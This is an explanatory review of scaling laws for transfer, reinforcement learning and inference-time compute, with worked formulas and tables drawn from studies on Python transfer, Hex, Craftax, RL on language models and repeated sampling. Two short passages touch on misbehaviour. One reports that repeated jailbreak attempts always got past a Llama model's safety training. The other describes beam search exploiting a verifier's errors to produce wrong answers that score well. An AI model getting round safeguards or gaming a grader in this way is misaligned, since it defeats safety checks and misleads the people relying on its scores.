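# Scaling laws beyond pretraining: transfer, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

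## Pretraining scaling laws and their extension to transfer

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from resources such as compute, data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The best-known scaling laws describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specific dataset. Reinforcement learning trains the model on rewards for its own attempts at a task. Inference-time compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer each question. Researchers measure both training and inference compute in FLOP (floating-point operations).

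Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, falls as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute. The gains were steady but small: doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Their fit also implied that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected that advice. The earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training takes smaller steps as it goes on) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. With schedules matched to each run, and more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow equally. Ten times the compute then buys a model about three times larger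 and three times more text, where the earlier fit had called for 5.5 times and 1.8 times. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute. The law now usually appears in their form,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no amount of either can remove.

This is a power law plus a constant. Many relations that later papers call scaling laws have other shapes, which matters when extrapolating. The numbers below are invented to illustrate three of these other shapes.

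| Compute | Power law (loss) | Log-linear law (score, %) | Sigmoid law (score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 50 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 60 | 94 |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Under the log-linear law, each tenfold increase adds ten points to the score, so the law must fail before the score passes 100. The sigmoid rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Its three middle values also lie on a straight line, so a researcher who measured only those could fit a log-linear law and miss the ceiling.

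### What pretraining is worth on a new task

The pretraining laws describe loss on text similar to the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other kinds of text and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but this does not show how much pretraining helps on a new task with little data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied that question in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), using Python as the new task.

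"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compares transformers trained in three ways: from scratch on Python, pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on Python, and pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other languages and then fine-tuned on Python. Model size and the amount of Python data each varied over four orders of magnitude, and all models were evaluated by their loss on held-out Python.

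The useful move was to measure the benefit in data instead of in loss. Take a pretrained model, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python and record its loss. Then find how many characters a model of the same size needs to reach that loss from scratch. The difference between that number and D_F is the effective data transferred, D_T: the extra Python that pretraining has, in effect, supplied. When data are scarce, a power law in two variables fits it well:

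D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T for 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 142 million characters |
| Half text, half other code | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 | 546 million characters |

The last column is a worked example. For the text-trained model, 300,000 to the power 0.18 is about 9.7, and 40 million to the power 0.38 is about 774. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, so pretraining has multiplied the effective amount of Python data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case to illustrate their definition and read a factor of roughly 1,000 off the curves. The formula is a single fit across all the model and dataset sizes, so it can be off by about a factor of two at any one point.

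Because the exponent on D_F is small, the multiplier shrinks as fine-tuning data increase. If the same model is given ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half and the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. Pretraining therefore helps most when fine-tuning data are scarce. When the amount of Python is small and fixed, models trained from scratch stop improving as they grow, whereas pretrained models keep improving at a reduced rate.

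For text-to-Python transfer, β is about twice α, which leads to the paper's best-known rule of thumb, that a tenfold larger model is worth about as much as a hundredfold larger fine-tuning dataset. Ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and a hundred times the fine-tuning data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. This ratio is specific to this pair of distributions. With the coefficients for the mixture, matching a tenfold larger model would take some 9,000 times the data. The two options give similar effective data but not necessarily the same loss, because D_T compares each model only with others of its own size.

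β came out the same for both kinds of pretraining, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends on the architecture and the target. They read α as a measure of distance between the pretraining data and the target, with smaller values meaning closer. Could the text models simply have met some stray Python on the web? To check, the team added a known dose, 0.3% of the text, which was about what would have explained the large models' performance before any fine-tuning. If stray Python had been the whole story, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so most of the effect was transfer.

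### Where the law stops holding

The fit covers what the paper calls the low-data regime, in which the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Beyond that point the fit becomes less reliable, and pretraining starts to hurt small models. Models with a million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining, and the pretrained ones failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which a small model cannot fully recover. They had done little hyperparameter tuning for the fine-tuning runs, and they acknowledge that better settings might remove the effect or that large models might not show it.

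The experiments were also limited to one target language and one architecture, and they included no supervised or reinforcement-learning tasks. Separate work studies whether reinforcement learning on one subject helps in others. The team failed to find a good formula for the loss of the from-scratch Python models, so their law gives the value of pretraining relative to a baseline that has to be measured each time.

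Part of the difficulty may lie with the standard formulas. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) point out two flaws in Hoffmann's equation. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, when it should level off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It also can't represent overfitting, where a larger model does worse on a fixed dataset. Their replacement keeps the loss between a floor and a ceiling and adds a term for overfitting. It had the lowest prediction error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs. When one resource is the bottleneck, the new curve is a sigmoid on a logarithmic axis, and the power law is its lower tail.

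### The gap that more pretraining cannot close

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did the opposite, using 15 checkpoints from the training of one 2.8-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia series. Each checkpoint went through fine-tuning on tiny samples from five datasets, for 750 runs in all. The fitted form, borrowed from earlier work on images, is

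L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E,

with p the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. (The exponents share their letters with Hernandez's but mean different things.) As p grows, the first term in the bracket dies away and G remains. This is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that only more fine-tuning data can reduce.

The fitted values show roughly how close this model already was to that limit. The middle column below gives the pretraining term, A · p^−α, at the last checkpoint (143,000 steps).

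| Fine-tuning dataset | Pretraining term left | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 0.05 | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 0.10 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Enron emails | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.01 | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1.76 |

In every row the gap is larger than what further pretraining could still remove, and for the invented biographies it is about fifty times larger. If this result generalises, the bottleneck is task-specific data. But G is hard to interpret. The cat genome has a small gap although it is very different from web text. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, which leaves little for a model to learn and so little to transfer. For the mathematics papers, the confidence interval for G reaches zero. The main limitation is that the study used only one model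 size. Barnett speculates that G shrinks as models grow, which would fit Hernandez's positive β, but did not test this. In practice developers increase model size and pretraining data together, and neither law covers that case.

Barnett's formula also assumes that more pretraining never hurts. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where it does. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. More pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and on several standard benchmarks it did only as well as a model with half the pretraining.

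To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and then perturbed the weights, first with random noise and later with ordinary fine-tuning. The same perturbation did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. At some point this growing fragility outweighs the improvement in the base model, so the loss after fine-tuning first falls and then rises as pretraining continues. The experiments show this U-shaped curve but don't give a scaling formula for it. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning delays the rise, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

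How much this matters for large models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in the small model began at roughly 2,500, so the larger models may be immune or may not have been trained on enough tokens to show it. The question matters in practice because Llama-3-8B, a widely used model from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

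### Tests outside language

Hernandez's law does not appear to describe transfer in general, because one of its exponents changes sign in another field. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula to transformers that had learned to diagnose heart recordings from labelled examples, with six other medical tasks as targets. Pretraining saved data on all six, but smaller models gained more. The exponent on model size was negative for every task, whereas Hernandez had found 0.38. The exponent on fine-tuning data ranged from 0.42 to 2.59 across the tasks reported. A value above 1 means that the multiplier grows with the fine-tuning set, the reverse of the Python result. This growth cannot continue for long, since a model with plenty of fine-tuning data has little left to gain. Li and colleagues also interpret a large exponent as a sign that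 two tasks are close, whereas Hernandez interpreted a small one that way.

I would not read this as a refutation. In the same paper, the labelled-data models stopped benefiting from size at about a million parameters because the pretraining data had become the bottleneck, which plausibly explains the negative sign.

 

In particle physics, by contrast, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that pretraining lowered the loss at all twelve model sizes tested, and by more for the larger ones. The benefit of pretraining therefore seems to grow or shrink with model size depending on whether a larger model can still learn more from the pretraining task.

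Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, use a simpler rule for CT, MRI and PET scans. They keep a power law plus a constant for each type of scan and count scans of another type at a fixed discount. By their estimates, 100 abdominal CT scans are worth about 32 brain MRI scans of one common type but only 4 head-and-neck PET scans, while 100 of those brain MRI scans are worth about 24 abdominal CTs. Fitted on budgets of up to 100,000 scans, the law predicted an average loss of 0.0227 at 200,000, close to the measured 0.0224. However, a single doubling is a short extrapolation, and a fixed discount cannot reproduce Hernandez's shrinking multiplier. For language models, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the power-law version and uses it to choose the mix of subjects in a fine-tuning set.

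The laws above are all fitted to experiments, whereas *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) derives one for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It identifies when pretraining improves the exponent, so that error falls faster as target data are added, and when it only lowers the error without changing the exponent. The exponent improves if the variation in the target data is concentrated in sufficiently fewer directions than in the source data, and if the source dataset grows more slowly than the target dataset but above a certain minimum rate. With the settings used in the paper's simulations, and a source dataset that grows as n^0.75, where n is the size of the target dataset, the error falls as n^−0.94, compared with n^−0.88 for target data alone and n^−0.75 for source data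 alone.

In the theory, fine-tuning has no better scaling exponent than training from scratch if the pretrained model stays fixed as target data increase. Shabanzadeh and colleagues found much the same pattern when they transferred GPT-2, a small language model, from web text to Python. With a fixed pretraining budget, fine-tuning did better than training from scratch on small amounts of Python, but the gap gradually closed as the amount increased. When the pretraining budget grew too, fine-tuning improved faster than training from scratch over the early part of the range, but much of that advantage disappeared once the models could make several passes over the Python data.

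## How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no natural measure of progress like the loss in pretraining, so researchers have to choose one, and the shape of the scaling law depends heavily on that choice.

### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provided an early and unusually clean result using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 Hex-playing programs with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning such games without human examples. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves, and a tree search looks ahead from them to find better ones. The program plays itself using the improved moves, and the network trains on the resulting games, which strengthens the next round of search.

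Hex suited the study because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and varied compute through the depth and width of the network and the length of training. Jones measured performance in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Elo has no natural zero, so Jones set zero at perfect play, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

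The best rating at each level of compute has a floor at random play and a ceiling at perfect play. Between them, it rises log-linearly, by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. The slope is the same on every board, but each step up in board size lowers the line by about 430 points, so perfect play needs about seven times as much compute. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed grows by a factor of more than 100,000.

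Because the spacing is regular, results on small boards predict results on large ones. When Jones fitted the formula only to the smaller boards, it forecast performance on the larger ones well, and the error shrank roughly exponentially with each board added to the fit. Unlike the pretraining laws, which extrapolate to bigger models on the same task, this formula also extrapolates to harder versions of the task. Jones cautions that the smoothness might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

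A log-linear law in Elo is also a power law in the odds of winning. On the usual 400-point scale, a player with a lead of Δ points has odds of 10^(Δ/400). At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, this becomes

odds of winning = (C₁/C₂)^(500/400) = (C₁/C₂)^1.25,

where C₁ and C₂ are the two players' training compute. Twice the compute gives odds of 2.4 to 1, or about 70% of games.

Jones reports that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time, and compares this with a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Doubling the draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that two thirds corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the power law relating playing strength to compute, whereas the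 Hex data imply about 1.3. The toy contest therefore understates how much compute helps in Hex. It overstates the effect in Connect Four and Pentago, where Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 using AlphaZero. They could not explain why their exponent differed from the one for Hex. The difference may come from the games themselves, or from how the networks were scaled, since Jones increased both depth and width while they increased only width.

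Some board games do not follow this pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that playing strength in Checkers and Oware rose with network size but then fell for the largest networks. Many lines of play in these games converge on a fairly small set of late positions, which therefore appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks evaluated those late positions more accurately but the more important early ones less accurately.

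### Trading training for search

AlphaZero can also use compute while it plays, by searching further before each move. Jones trained every agent with a search of 64 positions, then tested a selection of the 9×9 agents with searches of 1 to 512. An agent's rating rose along a sigmoid as the search grew. With ten times more training compute, an agent needed about fifteen times less search to reach the same rating, down to a minimum of one position.

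This trade-off also follows a power law, with the search compute needed for a given rating falling as training compute to the power −1.18. Jones was surprised that the two substitute so easily, and suggested that search is efficient because it has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all of them. Training happens once but search is repeated at every move, so more training uses less compute overall if the agent will play many games.

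### Single-player games

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo, a rating system that normally requires opponents, to compare agents that don't play against each other. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with a series of dungeons. They ran all the agents on the same set of game levels and counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner. The team calculated each agent's rating from these simulated matches, with random play set at zero.

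The best rating again increased linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The table shows the slopes converted to win rates with the same formula as for Hex.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent of the odds | Win rate with 2× compute | Win rate with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
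| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |

The last three rows are strikingly close, but "winning" means something different in the single-player games, so this may be a coincidence.

Zheng and colleagues fitted their lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and then tested them on larger runs. At ten times the compute, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in Starpilot and too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, they were too high in both games, by about 80 Elo or 11 points of win rate. With models sized according to the fitted laws, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 Elo in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, compared with the fitted 224. One tenfold increase is not enough to tell whether growth in Craftax is slowing or the result is noise.

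Raw reward was much harder to forecast than Elo. A straight line fitted the average score in Starpilot but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit the data. This is because designers set rewards by hand, so the points for a skill are a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. An agent can improve for a long time with little change in its score, which then jumps when the agent masters a skill worth many points. Elo depends only on which of two agents scored higher, so the size of the rewards does not matter. However, a rating describes an agent only relative to the others in the pool, so a forecast of 2,200 Elo is not enough to tell whether the agent will clear the third dungeon, for example.

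Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. They attribute this to a difference between the game's levels. On most levels the player must defeat eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first level it is already open. Agents learned to fight first, because fighting is easier, and stopped once they learned to find the entrance. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model had the advantage because it sees more of the game for the same compute. Researchers use the term ray interference when one source of reward suppresses learning about another. It arises from the combination of a particular reward scheme and learning algorithm, so other games could distort the scaling curve in other places, or by more.

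### A ceiling for language models

Reinforcement-learning studies of language models usually use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the solutions that scored above the average for that problem more likely. Performance is the share of correct answers on problems held back from training, and unlike Elo, it cannot exceed 100%.

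Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a sigmoid law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score that training would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid, the midpoint, is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. When B is 1.7, a typical value in the study, the model has made 2% of its gain at a tenth of the midpoint, 50% at the midpoint and 98% at ten times the midpoint.

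The sigmoid is closer to the Hex result than it looks. Rearranged, it reads

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B,

so the gain made so far, divided by the gain still to come, grows as a power of compute. The odds of winning in Hex grow in the same way, and the win rate of a Hex agent against a fixed opponent would trace a sigmoid too. The important difference is that the language model's ceiling can lie well below a perfect score.

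The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the curve and levelled off near 0.65. A power law plus a constant, fitted to the same hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0, and leaving out a few thousand more hours from the start lowered that estimate to 0.74. The two formulas agree when compute is far above the sigmoid's midpoint, where the sigmoid behaves like a power law, but forecasters mostly have data from below that range. The forecast covered only one doubling of compute and was tested on new problems from the same collection as the training set.

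The ceiling depends on the training method as well as on the model. In these experiments, one set of GPUs wrote the solutions and another updated the model. The two ran different software, so they computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors mattered. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. However, the 0.52 is an extrapolation from a short run, because the baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. In the team's final recipe, removing this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the higher precision still helped a larger one.

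Allowing solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress, and larger batches had the same effect. Short comparisons between methods are therefore risky, because the method that leads after a small run may have the lower ceiling. The larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

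### Straight line or S-curve

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports no ceiling and describes the gains from RL as "smooth" and "predictable". It reports that performance grows log-linearly with the number of RL steps on problems in the training data. It also reports steady improvement on held-out tasks, but doesn't specify a functional form.

The log-linear and sigmoid laws are compatible, since the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, and each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run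 levelled off and the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing margin.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence for either form. Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability towards strategies that work, both formulas approximate the true curve over a limited range of compute, but neither matches it exactly.

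A steeper sigmoid has a shorter straight stretch. At B = 1.7, the tangent at the midpoint would reach the ceiling after only a threefold increase in compute. For performance to stay log-linear over several tenfold increases in compute, the sigmoid would have to be much gentler than the one Khatri and colleagues found.

### The effect of model size and pretraining

The laws so far describe one model at a time. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted a third form, a power law in the error rate L (the share of problems the model gets wrong):

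log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

Here k is the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters. This efficiency rises with model size but levels off at K_max, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. For the base models, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. By this fit, ten times more RL compute cuts the error rate by about 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% for the 72-billion one, and by no more than 30% at any size.

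The fit predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same form fitted Llama 3 models, with a lower limit on efficiency. But the formula has no floor for error, so it implies that enough compute would remove every error. The power-law fit to the 100,000-hour run had the same flaw. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues note that their learning curves are S-shaped and fit a sigmoid that also matches the data. The evidence that efficiency levels off with model size comes mainly from the two largest models in the series.

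What a model learned before RL matters too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small chess models, since varying both stages at full scale would cost too much. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of model and pretraining budget, they fitted

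score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) · (log C − log C_ref),

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref is a fixed reference level of RL compute. This is a log-linear law, which Shen and colleagues derive as an approximation to the sigmoid because most of their runs stopped long before the ceiling.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at any given level of RL compute, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew. More pretraining tokens also increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while model size had a weaker effect on that gain. The best share of compute for RL rose with the total compute budget.

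The slopes come only from puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the stronger models were already close to the maximum score, which flattened their lines and hid the benefit of pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern between 10 and 200 billion tokens. This is consistent with the decline that Springer and colleagues found after very long pretraining, because this model stopped at 200 tokens per parameter, well before that decline began.

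### Transfer to other subjects

Most of these forecasts are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs, the fitted curves remained reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely changed their models' performance on coding and science, and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other subjects one improved where the other declined. Their explanation is that training makes a model more likely to use the strategies that worked in mathematics on any problem that resembles the training problems. This helps if those strategies suit the new task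 and hurts if they displace the ones it needs.

### Reliability and coverage

The results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 measures reliability and pass@k for large k measures how much the model can solve at all. In the chess experiments, RL steadily raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat for all but the smallest model, and extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. Shen and colleagues explained this by tracking the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made some very unlikely correct moves more likely but also reinforced wrong ones.

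Meta reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 for Muse Spark, though this was again measured on the training data. Cheng and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@1024 than the model they started from. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before reinforcement learning, training raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 51%.

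Their explanation is that pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand tries. Even if the model learns no new strategies, coverage grows when RL makes a rare but valid strategy more likely and shrinks when RL suppresses it. To look for new strategies directly, the team used a language model to classify the approaches in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. After RL, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of solutions used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of those approaches may be new, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model never uses them.

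## How performance grows with inference-time compute

A model can use extra compute on a question by making many separate attempts or by working longer on one. Separate attempts are the simpler case and produce a true power law.

### Repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage. For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts followed

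−log c ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. When coverage is high, −log c is almost the same as the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k, faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential decline on individual problems. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the way p varies between them.

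The derivation is short. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the problems that remain after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1). Averaging the failure rate over all problems then gives

share unsolved ≈ ∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. A smaller b means more problems near zero and slower progress. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of very hard problems.

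In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). The table compares this average with the failure rates on two single problems.

| Attempts | Failure rate, one problem with p = 0.5 | Failure rate, one problem with p = 0.01 | Average failure rate, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 9% |
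| 100 | practically 0 | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

Progress on a real benchmark can be slower. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. That implies an exponent of roughly 0.5, so a tenfold increase in attempts cut the number of unsolved problems to about a third. Only two problems remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so the end of the curve depends on those two.

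The law fails when the distribution of p has no such tail. Every jailbreak prompt (a request designed to get round a model's safety training) succeeded against one Llama model within the permitted number of attempts, and the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law. At the other extreme, the Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

Training can change the exponent too. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of fine-tuning, that more training data makes the pass@k curve steeper until its exponent reaches a limit set by the intrinsic difficulty of the problems. Levi recommends using compute for training until the exponent nears that limit, and for more attempts after that.

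These results measure coverage, but a user needs one answer, so someone or something has to choose among the attempts. When tests or proof checkers can identify correct attempts, higher coverage becomes usable performance. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. MATH has no such checker, and as coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, the best selection method that Brown and colleagues tried improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting, for example, cannot select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

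### Search, revision and difficulty

Repeated sampling spends the same amount on every problem and carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, looked for better ways to spend the compute. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH questions and compared several methods:

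- In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and a verifier, here a second model trained to score solutions, picks the best.
- In beam search, the verifier scores each step. The model writes several candidates for the first step, the search keeps those with the highest scores, and the model writes several continuations of each, until the solutions are complete.
- In sequential revision, the model writes an answer and then repeatedly tries to improve on it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model for this on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a correct one.

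The revision model's training data had no examples of correct answers to leave unchanged, and the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The verifier or a majority vote therefore selected the final answer from the whole sequence of answers.

Beam search did much better than best-of-N with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. This is probably because a strong search exploits the verifier's errors, finding solutions that score well but are wrong. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On the easiest questions, beam search got worse as the budget grew. It kept its lead on fairly hard questions, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth. When the model revised its answers, one long sequence of revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions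 and fresh attempts.

Snell and colleagues then chose the best method separately for each of five difficulty levels. This roughly matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute, using 16 answers instead of 64 for search and 64 instead of 256 for revision. They summarize the reduction as two to four times. However, these figures exclude the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 answers per question. That is more than ten times the 192 answers saved in the revision example, so a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

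### A small model against a larger one

The same study compared this extra inference with a model about 14 times larger. Pretraining a model with N parameters takes about 6 · N · D_pretrain FLOP, and running it takes about 2 · N · D_inference, where the two D's are the numbers of tokens processed in each stage. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. If the small model spends the whole difference on inference, it can multiply its normal inference compute by

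M + 3 · (D_pretrain / D_inference) · (M − 1).

With M = 14 and an inference-to-pretraining token ratio of 0.16, this is 14 + 39/0.16, or about 258 times. It falls to 63 times at a ratio of 0.79 and 16 times at a ratio of 22, because the more the model is used, the more answers share the compute saved in pretraining.

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions or with light use, while the larger one did better on the hardest questions or with heavy use. The comparison favoured the small model in two ways. The larger model gave a single answer, with no search or voting, and Snell and colleagues enlarged it without adding training data, which Hoffmann's results suggest is a poor use of pretraining compute. The trade-off between pretraining and inference compute is also less regular than the one Jones found between training and search in Hex, because extra inference compute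 gave almost no improvement on the hardest questions.

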